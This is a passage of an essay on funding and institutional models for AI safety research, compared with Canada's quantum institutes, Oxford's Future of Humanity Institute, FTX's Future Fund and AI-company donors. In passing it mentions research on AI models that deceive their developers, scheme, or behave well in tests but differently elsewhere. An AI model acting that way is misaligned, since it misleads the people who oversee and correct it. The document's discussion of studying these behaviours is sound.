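| LawZero | About US$30 million in 2025 | None | None of its own | Offices and planned computers | Most, if the governments pay in full | Bengio |

The first gifts to AI safety organisations were often as large as IQI's, and Redwood's was nearly twice as large. But most of them paid for a team to work on its leaders' plan, while IQI's funding let about ten postdocs choose their own research. Independent AI safety groups also train few doctoral students, and they don't construct buildings because their experiments can run on computers anywhere.

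### Why the differences exist

The biggest difference is the competition for staff. Preskill faced very little in 2001, but AI companies are eager to hire safety researchers, pay them several times a postdoc's salary and can add shares, which a non-profit can't. Anca Dragan, one of Russell's original collaborators at CHAI, later took charge of safety research at Google DeepMind. A donor who pays for one more post may therefore only be moving someone who would have worked on safety at a company. The donor still gets a researcher whose employer has no product to sell, which is most of the value for work like METR's.

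AI safety organisations also differ from IQC in their access to what they study. IQC could build its own qubits, but no university can afford to build a leading AI model. Researchers can download weaker models and study them freely, which is enough for much useful work. To find out whether the newest model would deceive its developers, however, they must ask those developers for access, sometimes before release. METR relies on access from developers, while LawZero is buying computers. Governments offer a third route through the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that Canada joined in 2025. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the fund provides grants of up to C$1.8 million and computing "beyond typical academic reach". Recipients can stay in their existing departments.

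Many funders also expect the decisive events within years, so an endowment looks wasteful to them. MIRI's budget for 2026 is about US$8 million. Covering that forever would take a US$200 million endowment paying out 4% a year. A donor who thought that everything important would happen in the next five years could use the same money to fund five organisations of MIRI's size for that long. MIRI aims for two years of reserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a smaller group, aims for 12 months, and Forethought warned in its *2025 Fundraiser* that its baseline funding would run out in mid-December 2026.

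This reasoning is sound if the forecast is right. If the forecast is ten years too early, the donor will have paid for five temporary teams and have none left when they are needed. Lazaridis didn't have to rely on such a forecast, because nothing terrible would happen if quantum computers arrived before Perimeter had finished its research.

AI safety researchers agree less than quantum information researchers about what a good result is. In quantum error correction, anyone competent could check whether a new code corrected the errors its inventor claimed. METR can check whether a model finishes a task, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a very capable model is safe, since a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. The organisations also disagree about what to produce. LawZero wants to build a safer kind of AI, Redwood wants methods for using models that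 nobody trusts, and MIRI thinks such work will come too late.

When Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, it recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least US$2 million a year and that at least one of its technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Spending and reputation are sensible things to track, but neither measures whether the centre has discovered anything. A funder who must rely on reputation has good reason to support several groups with different ideas and to keep the grants short.

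### One large institute or many small groups

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, argues that its research needs large-scale computing power and a large international team, and that commercial laboratories won't put safety first. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave a different reason for funding LawZero, saying the work would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Governments backed the quantum centres for much the same reason. That national aim could become awkward for LawZero, which wants its AI to be a global public good.

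The case for permanent institutes is older and more modest. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that philanthropists' successful attempts to build fields very commonly included new academic centres. Centres may have been just as common in unsuccessful attempts, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published for the same organisation a year later, covered subjects such as bioethics, geriatrics and cryonics, but not quantum information. Few people in AI safety seem to have used the quantum institutes as a model.

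Supporters of small groups argue that early money matters most. Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who can back a project within days without asking a committee. *Regranting in 2026* describes how three of them gave US$335,000 in 2023 to Apollo Research, then an eight-person organisation a few months old, which later built some of the first tests for scheming by AI systems. Another project, the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, was running part-time on US$35,000 a year when it received US$38,000, and now has five full-time staff. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is based on the same idea and exists to fill urgent gaps.

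Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about US$26,000. Grants from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, averaged nearly US$1.8 million. A bad US$26,000 grant costs little, and a small group can close easily if its idea fails. But the successes that regrantors describe are groups that survived, and ChinaTalk's later funders include Coefficient Giving. Small early grants work best when a larger funder is ready to pay for the second year, just as IQI's short posts worked best when other institutes were hiring.

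## Inside or outside a university

Most donor-founded AI safety groups are independent charities, while most quantum institutes belong to universities. Waterloo allows the clearest comparison because Lazaridis funded both an independent institute and a university one there, located a few minutes apart. In AI safety, the best-documented example is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the university closed after 19 years.

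### What Perimeter gave up

Perimeter can appoint anyone it likes and excuse them from teaching. But it can't award degrees, and it can't enter most of the competitions for public research money in Canada. According to ISED, Perimeter's researchers qualify for only one of NSERC's programmes, the Discovery Grants, and have to apply through a post at a university. NSERC pays the university, not Perimeter. From 2015 to 2019 Perimeter's researchers won C$2 million from these grants, or at most half a million a year. They could spend it on graduate students but not on postdocs, who made up 60% of the institute's resident researchers in 2019–20.

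Perimeter got around this by seeking money directly from governments. From 2007, ISED and Ontario each committed C$10 million a year under successive five-year agreements, and each contribution was at least 20 times as large as the Discovery Grants. Perimeter could spend this money on postdocs and new subjects, but it depended on ministers, who could change their minds. ISED supplied 31% of Perimeter's funding in the four years to 2020, counting donors' pledges, and about 16% of IQC's in the six years to 2020. IQC's professors could also compete for the ordinary grants open to universities. Being outside a university therefore made Perimeter more reliant on one ministry.

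IQC also saved money by using the University of Waterloo's existing management systems, which Industry Canada counted in its favour. IQC spent C$3.2 million of its C$50 million federal grant on management, administration and finance. Perimeter had to build its own systems for these functions.

### Sharing a professor

Cross-appointments partly made up for the damage. A theorist with posts at both Waterloo and Perimeter gets doctoral students and access to NSERC funding from the university, and gets visitors and a building full of postdocs from Perimeter. In 2019–20 Perimeter and IQC jointly recruited three people on these terms. By 2021 Perimeter's postdocs in quantum information had cross-appointments, and all its associate faculty in the field had them with IQC. Another scheme let between 108 and 119 researchers from 34 institutions, mostly Canadian universities, visit Perimeter informally.

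Joint appointments have limits as a remedy. NSERC's money still can't pay a postdoc. Each appointment also needs a department's agreement, so Perimeter loses some of the freedom that Burton wanted it to have. And joint appointments only work near a university that wants the same people.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study what might destroy or transform humanity. That year James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom and three researchers for three years. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

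A project on particle accelerators shows why the work had no obvious department. Physicists had calculated that a new accelerator was extremely unlikely to destroy the planet. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the calculation might be wrong. In an invented example, the calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

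For its first decade FHI had to take whatever money it could find. It studied the ethics of human enhancement for the European Union and risk models for an insurer. Then *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, became a bestseller and donors became much more generous. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 staff. It also paid for doctoral students across Oxford, in subjects from law to zoology, which an independent institute would have found hard.

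But FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. Sandberg writes that senior people from other disciplines were "nearly impossible" to appoint. An administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The journalist Tom Ough describes a more serious case (in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). In 2020 Jan Kulveit was leading a group that forecast the spread of Covid, and a donor offered to pay for it to cover the whole world. The university found the money too difficult to accept because some of it would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

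The faculty had complaints too. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty got the bills. These are small matters, but by then FHI was larger than the faculty that had to administer it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI and the faculty also had a deeper disagreement. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

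### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, with occasional exceptions. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent. By mid-2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided on the closure after doing so. The university also told the student newspaper, Cherwell, that this was a "difficult decision", and thanked the researchers (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent it detailed questions, it repeated the first statement, which doesn't mention the freeze. Bostrom told him the university's stated reason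 was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

Every former staff member Ough spoke to thought the freeze was meant to throttle the institute. The faculty's limited administrative capacity is also a plausible explanation, and Sandberg partly blames it for the unspent money. But if capacity had been the whole problem, moving FHI elsewhere should have solved it. FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics department and leaving the university altogether. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the transfer to physics, but have produced no public evidence. They were also reluctant to lose the Oxford name, so they caused some of the delay themselves.

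In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light, which added to the difficulties. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and the university said no. In any case, the freeze had begun more than two years before the email surfaced.

Sandberg accepts in his report that FHI was partly to blame, writing that "We did not invest enough in university politics". He is probably right, but more attention to politics might not have been enough. IQC answers to a committee that includes three deans, while FHI depended on the philosophy faculty alone. Philosophy was only part of FHI's work, and a philosophy faculty has no strong reason to want more engineers and biologists.

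The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford institute, was founded in 2018 and worked on related questions in a much more conventional way. It published in leading philosophy and economics journals and sent trainees on to places like Stanford, Chicago and MIT. In 2024 admirers could cite it as proof that an institute of this kind could coexist with the faculty, but it closed in July 2025, and its website gives no reason. The Institute for Ethics in AI, which belongs to the same faculty, was still advertising jobs in August 2026 (Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vacancies*), so the faculty evidently doesn't object to institutes as such or to AI as a subject.

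### The team that left

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already left. GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage AI. In 2021 its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his post there, so it became an independent non-profit. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* also mentions "much lower administrative overhead" as an attraction. Sandberg says more bluntly that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

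So the remedy that had worked in Waterloo, letting one person belong to two institutions, failed in Oxford. Whatever Oxford's reasons were, there was a decent case for refusing to allow this. Perimeter shares its professors with a university that has much the same aims, but GovAI advises on how to regulate companies like DeepMind. When GovAI announced that Dafoe would stay on as co-leader, a reader asked how it could study regulation fairly with a DeepMind employee in charge. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and it later published a policy.

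After its first year outside Oxford, GovAI reported more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. By July 2022 it had received nearly US$3 million from Open Philanthropy (encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*). Its research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, when a record 74 people took its three-month fellowships in London and Washington (GovAI's annual report for 2025). Some of this would have happened anywhere, because demand for advice on AI rose enormously in those years. GovAI also left with a reputation and a group of researchers it had built up at Oxford. Still, it seems unlikely to have grown like this under a hiring freeze. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

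### Speed and pay

Speed is the best argument for independence, and it holds in both fields. IQC added professors much more slowly than postdocs, and FHI had millions of pounds it couldn't use. Defenders of universities would reply that slow hiring prevents serious mistakes. FHI's record gives them some support, since it took chances on unusual people and offered only about 30% of them a second contract. But its contracts lasted two or three years, which limited the harm a mistake could do. Delay also matters more in AI safety if the important decisions really are only a few years away, because advice to a government, unlike a theorem about entanglement, may be useless a year later.

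Universities have fixed pay scales, which makes hiring difficult in both fields now that companies want the same people. FHI had to follow Oxford's. Oxford offered £45,585 to £54,395 a year for a senior communications officer at the Institute for Ethics in AI (University of Oxford's *Job Description*). Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) describes a Yale law graduate who came to FHI as an unpaid intern and became a junior administrator on very low pay because of the salary rules. An independent group can offer more than that. A university can best compete by offering a permanent post, but FHI rarely could.

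### Computers, reputation and publishing

A university's laboratories are an advantage for quantum experiments, though an independent institute can sometimes borrow equipment. Perimeter's machine learning laboratory got access to quantum hardware through IQC, Harvard, Google and IBM, but borrowing works only if some institutions have their own equipment. Universities largely lack this advantage in AI safety. CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*), which gives its researchers expert colleagues, but they depend on companies for access to the most advanced models, as METR does.

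A university's name helps most when the subject sounds odd. In 2005 an independent philosopher warning about superintelligent machines would have struggled to get a hearing, whereas FHI's staff briefed the British parliament and the United Nations. Perimeter did without a university's name, but it started with far more money and could recruit people who were already respected. The name seems to matter less as a subject matures. GovAI has published in *Science* and at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and its alumni have found jobs in the US Senate and the British government's AI Security Institute. Students who want academic careers still need a university, because only universities can give them doctorates.

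Universities and independent institutes can each claim to protect the freedom to publish. FHI's early researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, partly because outsiders sat on the panels that appointed them. Perimeter's postdocs faced no such panels. But a professor with tenure can criticise a donor or a company without risking a salary, and most people at independent groups can't. Tenure's protection matters more in AI safety, because a finding that a new model is dangerous could cost its developer a great deal of money, while few people stand to lose money over the meaning of quantum theory.

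### When the founder leaves

Perimeter survived Burton's abrupt departure in 2007, and IQC survived several changes of director. GovAI has grown under Ben Garfinkel since Dafoe went to DeepMind. Both independent groups and university institutes can therefore outlast their founders, as long as someone else has the authority to run them.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), resigned in 2021. His letter told Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. When Oxford suspended Bostrom two years later, the staff asked what would happen to the institute. The university would discuss this only with Bostrom, as director, but it had forbidden him to do any FHI business.

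Founding an institute inside a university makes its work more permanent only if professorships come with it, as they did at IQC and CHAI. FHI had Oxford's name and was bound by its rules, but most of its researchers were on contracts that the faculty could let expire.

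## What happens when a few donors pay for a field

Most institutes worry that their donor will stop paying, but the Future of Humanity Institute closed without having spent much of its largest gift. Perimeter and IQC could hardly have started without Mike Lazaridis. In AI safety, more than half of the known funding in 2025 probably came from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

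### One donor or a committee

A single donor can decide quickly and then wait decades for results. Perimeter's first scientists started work about two years after Lazaridis hired Howard Burton, and no voters or shareholders could demand a quick return on Lazaridis's gift.

A single donor can also back an idea that most experts dislike. Suppose one expert in ten thinks a proposal is brilliant and the other nine think it is silly. A donor who relies on one expert, chosen at random, has a 10% chance of funding it. A panel of nine experts that decides by majority has a less than 0.1% chance. If ten donors each consult a different expert, there is a 65% chance that at least one donor funds it.

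When nine in ten experts find an idea silly, they are usually right. But many good physicists thought quantum computing was hopeless in 1994, and one exception like that can make up for many failures.

By the same numbers, a field's only donor turns down nine in ten requests, and those researchers have nowhere else to ask. The donor's priorities can also change. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, stopped supporting several smaller subjects that Open Philanthropy had been funding on its behalf.

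Critics also worry that researchers will avoid criticising the person who pays them. This is hard to study because a decision not to write a critical paper leaves no record.

### BlackBerry's fall

Lazaridis had given more than C$170 million to Perimeter and C$120 million to IQC by 2022, according to Quantum Valley Investments' *Mike Lazaridis*. He had promised about four-fifths of this by the end of 2008. BlackBerry's shares peaked in the summer of 2008 and lost more than 90% of their value over the next four years. Lazaridis left the company's board in May 2013.

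In 2016, Henderson still puts his gifts to Perimeter at C$150 million, the same total as in 2008. The institute came through those years well because it already had most of his money. If he had kept his shares and promised Perimeter yearly payments instead, he might have had to cut them just as the institute finished doubling the size of its building.

By then other people were paying most of the bills. Henderson's figures, from KPMG's evaluation, cover everything Perimeter had received from its founding until 2016:

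| Source | C$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis | 150.0 | 30% |
| Other private gifts | 73.5 | 15% |
| Federal government | 139.0 | 28% |
| Ontario | 126.6 | 26% |
| Other private support | 7.1 | 1% |

### Did the gifts draw in public money?

A matching gift changes what a government gets for its money. Suppose a minister has C$50 million and thinks a physics institute would bring the country 80 cents of benefit for every dollar it costs. She should not fund one alone. But if a donor offers to match her money, her C$50 million buys an institute that costs C$100 million and brings C$80 million of benefit, so she should accept.

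This works only if the donor would otherwise keep the money. Lazaridis announced his C$100 million for Perimeter in 2000, and the federal department ISED made its first grant in 2002, so the federal government could have let him pay alone. His offer to IQC put more pressure on others because he promised to match whatever the university committed.

Governments use the same device in reverse. Perimeter's federal agreement for 2012–2017 required it to raise a dollar elsewhere for every federal dollar. ISED reported in 2017 that each federal dollar had "leveraged" C$2.56. That seems to overstate how much money federal funding attracted, because the ratio almost exactly matches the totals in the table and so appears to include the C$100 million that Lazaridis had pledged before Ottawa gave anything.

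Ottawa could say its grants attracted the other C$357 million, but Ontario could equally claim C$370 million and Lazaridis C$346 million. Those claims add up to more than C$1 billion, over twice what Perimeter had received. Ontario gave Perimeter as much each year as Ottawa did, so if provincial money counted towards the match, as it did in the C$2.56 figure, Perimeter could have met the condition without any private gifts.

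The later figures have similar problems. ISED counted C$130 million for Perimeter from 2016–17 to 2019–20, of which it supplied C$40 million (31%) itself. The rest includes C$21 million in pledges. ISED describes most of the remainder as private donations, some of which would arrive only after 2020. If the total leaves out Ontario's C$40 million for those years, ISED's share was about 23%.

ISED supplied C$30 million of IQC's C$183 million in funding from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and its evaluators credited the institute with leveraging five times the department's money. But the other C$153 million includes grants from other federal bodies, among them the C$76.3 million that Waterloo won for quantum technologies in 2016. If ISED counted all of that award, federal taxpayers provided at least 58% of IQC's funding, and much of the money it was credited with leveraging was also federal.

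The order of events is better evidence. Both governments started paying soon after Lazaridis did, and neither would have been likely to build a large institute for theoretical physics in Waterloo on its own, so his gifts very probably drew public money there. It is less clear that they increased what Canada spent on physics, because Sherbrooke and the University of British Columbia won about C$100 million from the same federal fund as Waterloo.

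The evidence that public money attracted private donors is weaker. It comes from interviewees, many with a stake in the grants, who said that government support made an institute look secure. The evaluators could have checked whether private donors gave less after Ontario ended its operating support for IQC in 2018–19, but they reported no such comparison.

### What governments pay for now

Perimeter's latest federal agreement is smaller than the previous ones. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records C$34.4 million from August 2024 to March 2029, or about C$7.4 million a year, down from C$10 million. Ontario increased its funding, to C$36 million over three years, according to Perimeter Institute. That money runs out in 2027, so Perimeter will soon have to ask Ontario for funding again.

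Canada is meanwhile spending more on quantum technology. The 2025 federal budget set aside C$334.3 million over five years, and Tech Newsday's *Ottawa launches quantum funding push to keep Canadian top players at home* (2025) reports that the first part funded the programme for four companies outside Waterloo. In March 2026 the National Research Council announced more than C$161 million over five years for quantum technology in defence and security, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing's *National Research Council Canada to invest in quantum-related defence and security applications*.

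Waterloo's researchers can compete for some of this. Grosman's *Waterloo quantum research gets $16 million boost* reports that thirteen of them won C$16.2 million in federal grants for 16 projects. But the money favours companies, defined projects and defence, and institutes present themselves accordingly. The Institute for Quantum Computing's response to the budget, *IQC welcomes Canada's strong commitment to quantum technology and talent development*, pointed to the institute's 25 start-ups and the 650 people they had employed. Governments have preferences too, and Canada's current ones would not lead it to found a group to study the meaning of quantum theory.

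### How much of AI safety depends on one funder

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding can be roughly estimated from its published list of grants. According to Manifund, its main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth US$324.3 million. The estimates for all funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to a little over US$500 million, so Coefficient Giving gave roughly three-fifths of the total. If it had stopped giving, the other funders would have had to give almost three times as much to fill the gap.

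The true share may be higher, because the list leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't publish. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's total grants for all causes in 2025 at about US$1 billion but has no figure for unpublished AI safety grants.

The share seems to be falling in 2026 as other funders grow:

| Funder | 2025, US$ | 2026, US$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 324 million in listed AI grants | 241 million in listed AI grants by about mid-year; 1 billion planned for all catastrophic risks |
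| Longview, which advises wealthy donors | Over 60 million | About 350 million, if the first half's pace continues |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Not stated | 100 million planned |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About 34 million for all causes | 20–40 million planned |

The bulletin's estimates for 2026 total about US$1.8 billion. Doubling Coefficient Giving's listed grants for the half-year puts its share at about 27%. If all of its US$1 billion went to AI safety, its share would be 55%, but some will go to other dangers, such as pandemics, so the share is probably between a quarter and a half. Even a quarter is close to Lazaridis's share of Perimeter's income by 2016, and he was funding one institute rather than most of a field.

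### The donor who vanished

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least US$100 million that year to protect humanity's long-term future. AI safety was one of its main interests. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about US$132 million, according to its own update.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Groups that had relied on promised grants to hire people or sign leases had to find the money elsewhere. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

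Some grantees also faced demands to return money they had already received. Bankruptcy law can let a failed company's administrators recover payments it made before the collapse and share the money among its creditors. FTX had paid the Center for AI Safety US$6.5 million in 2022, and the administrators went to court for its records. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects, agreed to repay US$26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return US$1.25 million. There seems to be no complete public count of what grantees lost.

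The collapse also made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, just as that funder paused most new commitments in the programmes that included AI safety while it decided what to do. It still made its first general grant to the Center for AI Safety that November, which must have helped replace the FTX money.

Lazaridis's fortune also shrank enormously, but nobody had any reason to ask Perimeter to return his gifts. An institute can protect itself against a donor's later losses by getting the money early and investing it outside the donor's business, but it may still have to give the money back if the donor stole it.

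### Money from AI companies

One of FTX's most valuable assets was a stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The administrators sold it for more than US$1.3 billion. Money from shares like these may soon pay for much of AI safety work.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public. For every US$10 billion their shares are worth, they would give US$8 billion, over four times the bulletin's estimate for the whole of AI safety in 2026. But they may give much of it to other causes, and a pledge can take decades to pay. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent, owned about a quarter of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring. The foundation announced plans to spend US$25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

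The people who would receive this money often study the companies it comes from. Suppose a charity holds US$1 billion in one AI company's shares and pays a group US$5 million a year to test the company's models. If the group reports a serious danger and the shares fall by 5%, the charity loses US$50 million, ten times what it pays the group each year. The group's staff can work this out, so they could feel pressure to stay quiet even if nobody threatens them. The charity may also come to favour research that makes AI products safer over campaigns to stop companies selling them.

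Giving the shares to a charity removes the donor's personal profit but leaves the charity dependent on the company. An unusual arrangement also lets Anthropic's founders give away their equity while keeping 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A group could therefore end up criticising a company that its donors still run.

This conflict already exists on a smaller scale. Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as lead investor. Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the charity now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Tallinn supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, so three of the four funders in the table above are linked to that round.

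Donors don't always let their investments determine what they support. Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, recently gave US$10 million to MIRI, whose proposed halt would apply to Anthropic too. But a grantee can't count on every investor to fund work that conflicts with their investments.

### Remedies that people have tried

Perimeter Institute's endowment can cover costs that its grants and donations don't. Its *Summarized Financial Statements* (2025) list investments of C$468.6 million in March 2025. In the year to July 2024, the institute spent C$36.0 million and received C$17.0 million in government grants and C$5.0 million in donations. Investment income of C$56.8 million more than covered the gap.

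That was a good year for markets. At a more cautious 4%, the investments would yield about C$19 million a year, or half the institute's costs. If every government and donor stopped giving, Perimeter could keep spending at the same rate for about 18 years, assuming it earned 4% after inflation. Few AI safety groups could last more than two years without new funding. Public grants helped build this reserve, because without them Perimeter would have had to spend more of Lazaridis's money on salaries. The protection isn't absolute, since the board itself restricted nearly all of the reserve and a future board could presumably lift those restrictions.

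An institute can also look for more donors. Perimeter's private campaign has reached C$90 million in commitments, and donors cover over a third of its operating budget, according to Perimeter Institute's *Advancing Perimeter's Mission*. The accounts suggest that the donor share varies a lot, with donations equal to 14% of spending in the year to July 2024 and 33% in the next eight months. New donors also favour particular subjects. Carlo Fidani's C$20 million supports a centre for cosmology, and another C$10 million pays for one on quantum matter, according to Perimeter Institute.

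In AI safety, several funders may be less independent than they look. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, obtained more than US$30 million in commitments in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on Tuna and Moskovitz
- Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded
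- the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Tallinn
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy paid to launch
- the AI Safety Fund, which has the support of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' own association

FAR.AI's funding is much safer with five supporters than with one, because all five are unlikely to lose interest at once. But a crash in the value of AI companies, including one caused by a research finding, could hurt most of them together.

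Public agencies don't own shares in the companies, and they kept Caltech's institute going for more than 20 years. But their funding can also shrink or end, as Perimeter's smaller federal grant and Ontario's withdrawal from IQC show. A government that wants a national AI industry may also dislike bad news about it. Public money is most useful alongside private money, because a change of minister and a fall in the stock market rarely have the same cause, so an institute with both sources is less likely to lose them at once.

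Regranting, the method Manifund uses, makes it more likely that somebody will support an odd idea, but it doesn't make the funding more secure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly asks several advisers to judge each application. In 2025 they recommended 89 organisations, and about 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. The FTX Future Fund used regranting heavily, and people outside its staff had chosen 168 of its first 262 grants. They made their judgements largely independently of one another, but every grant came from the same fortune.
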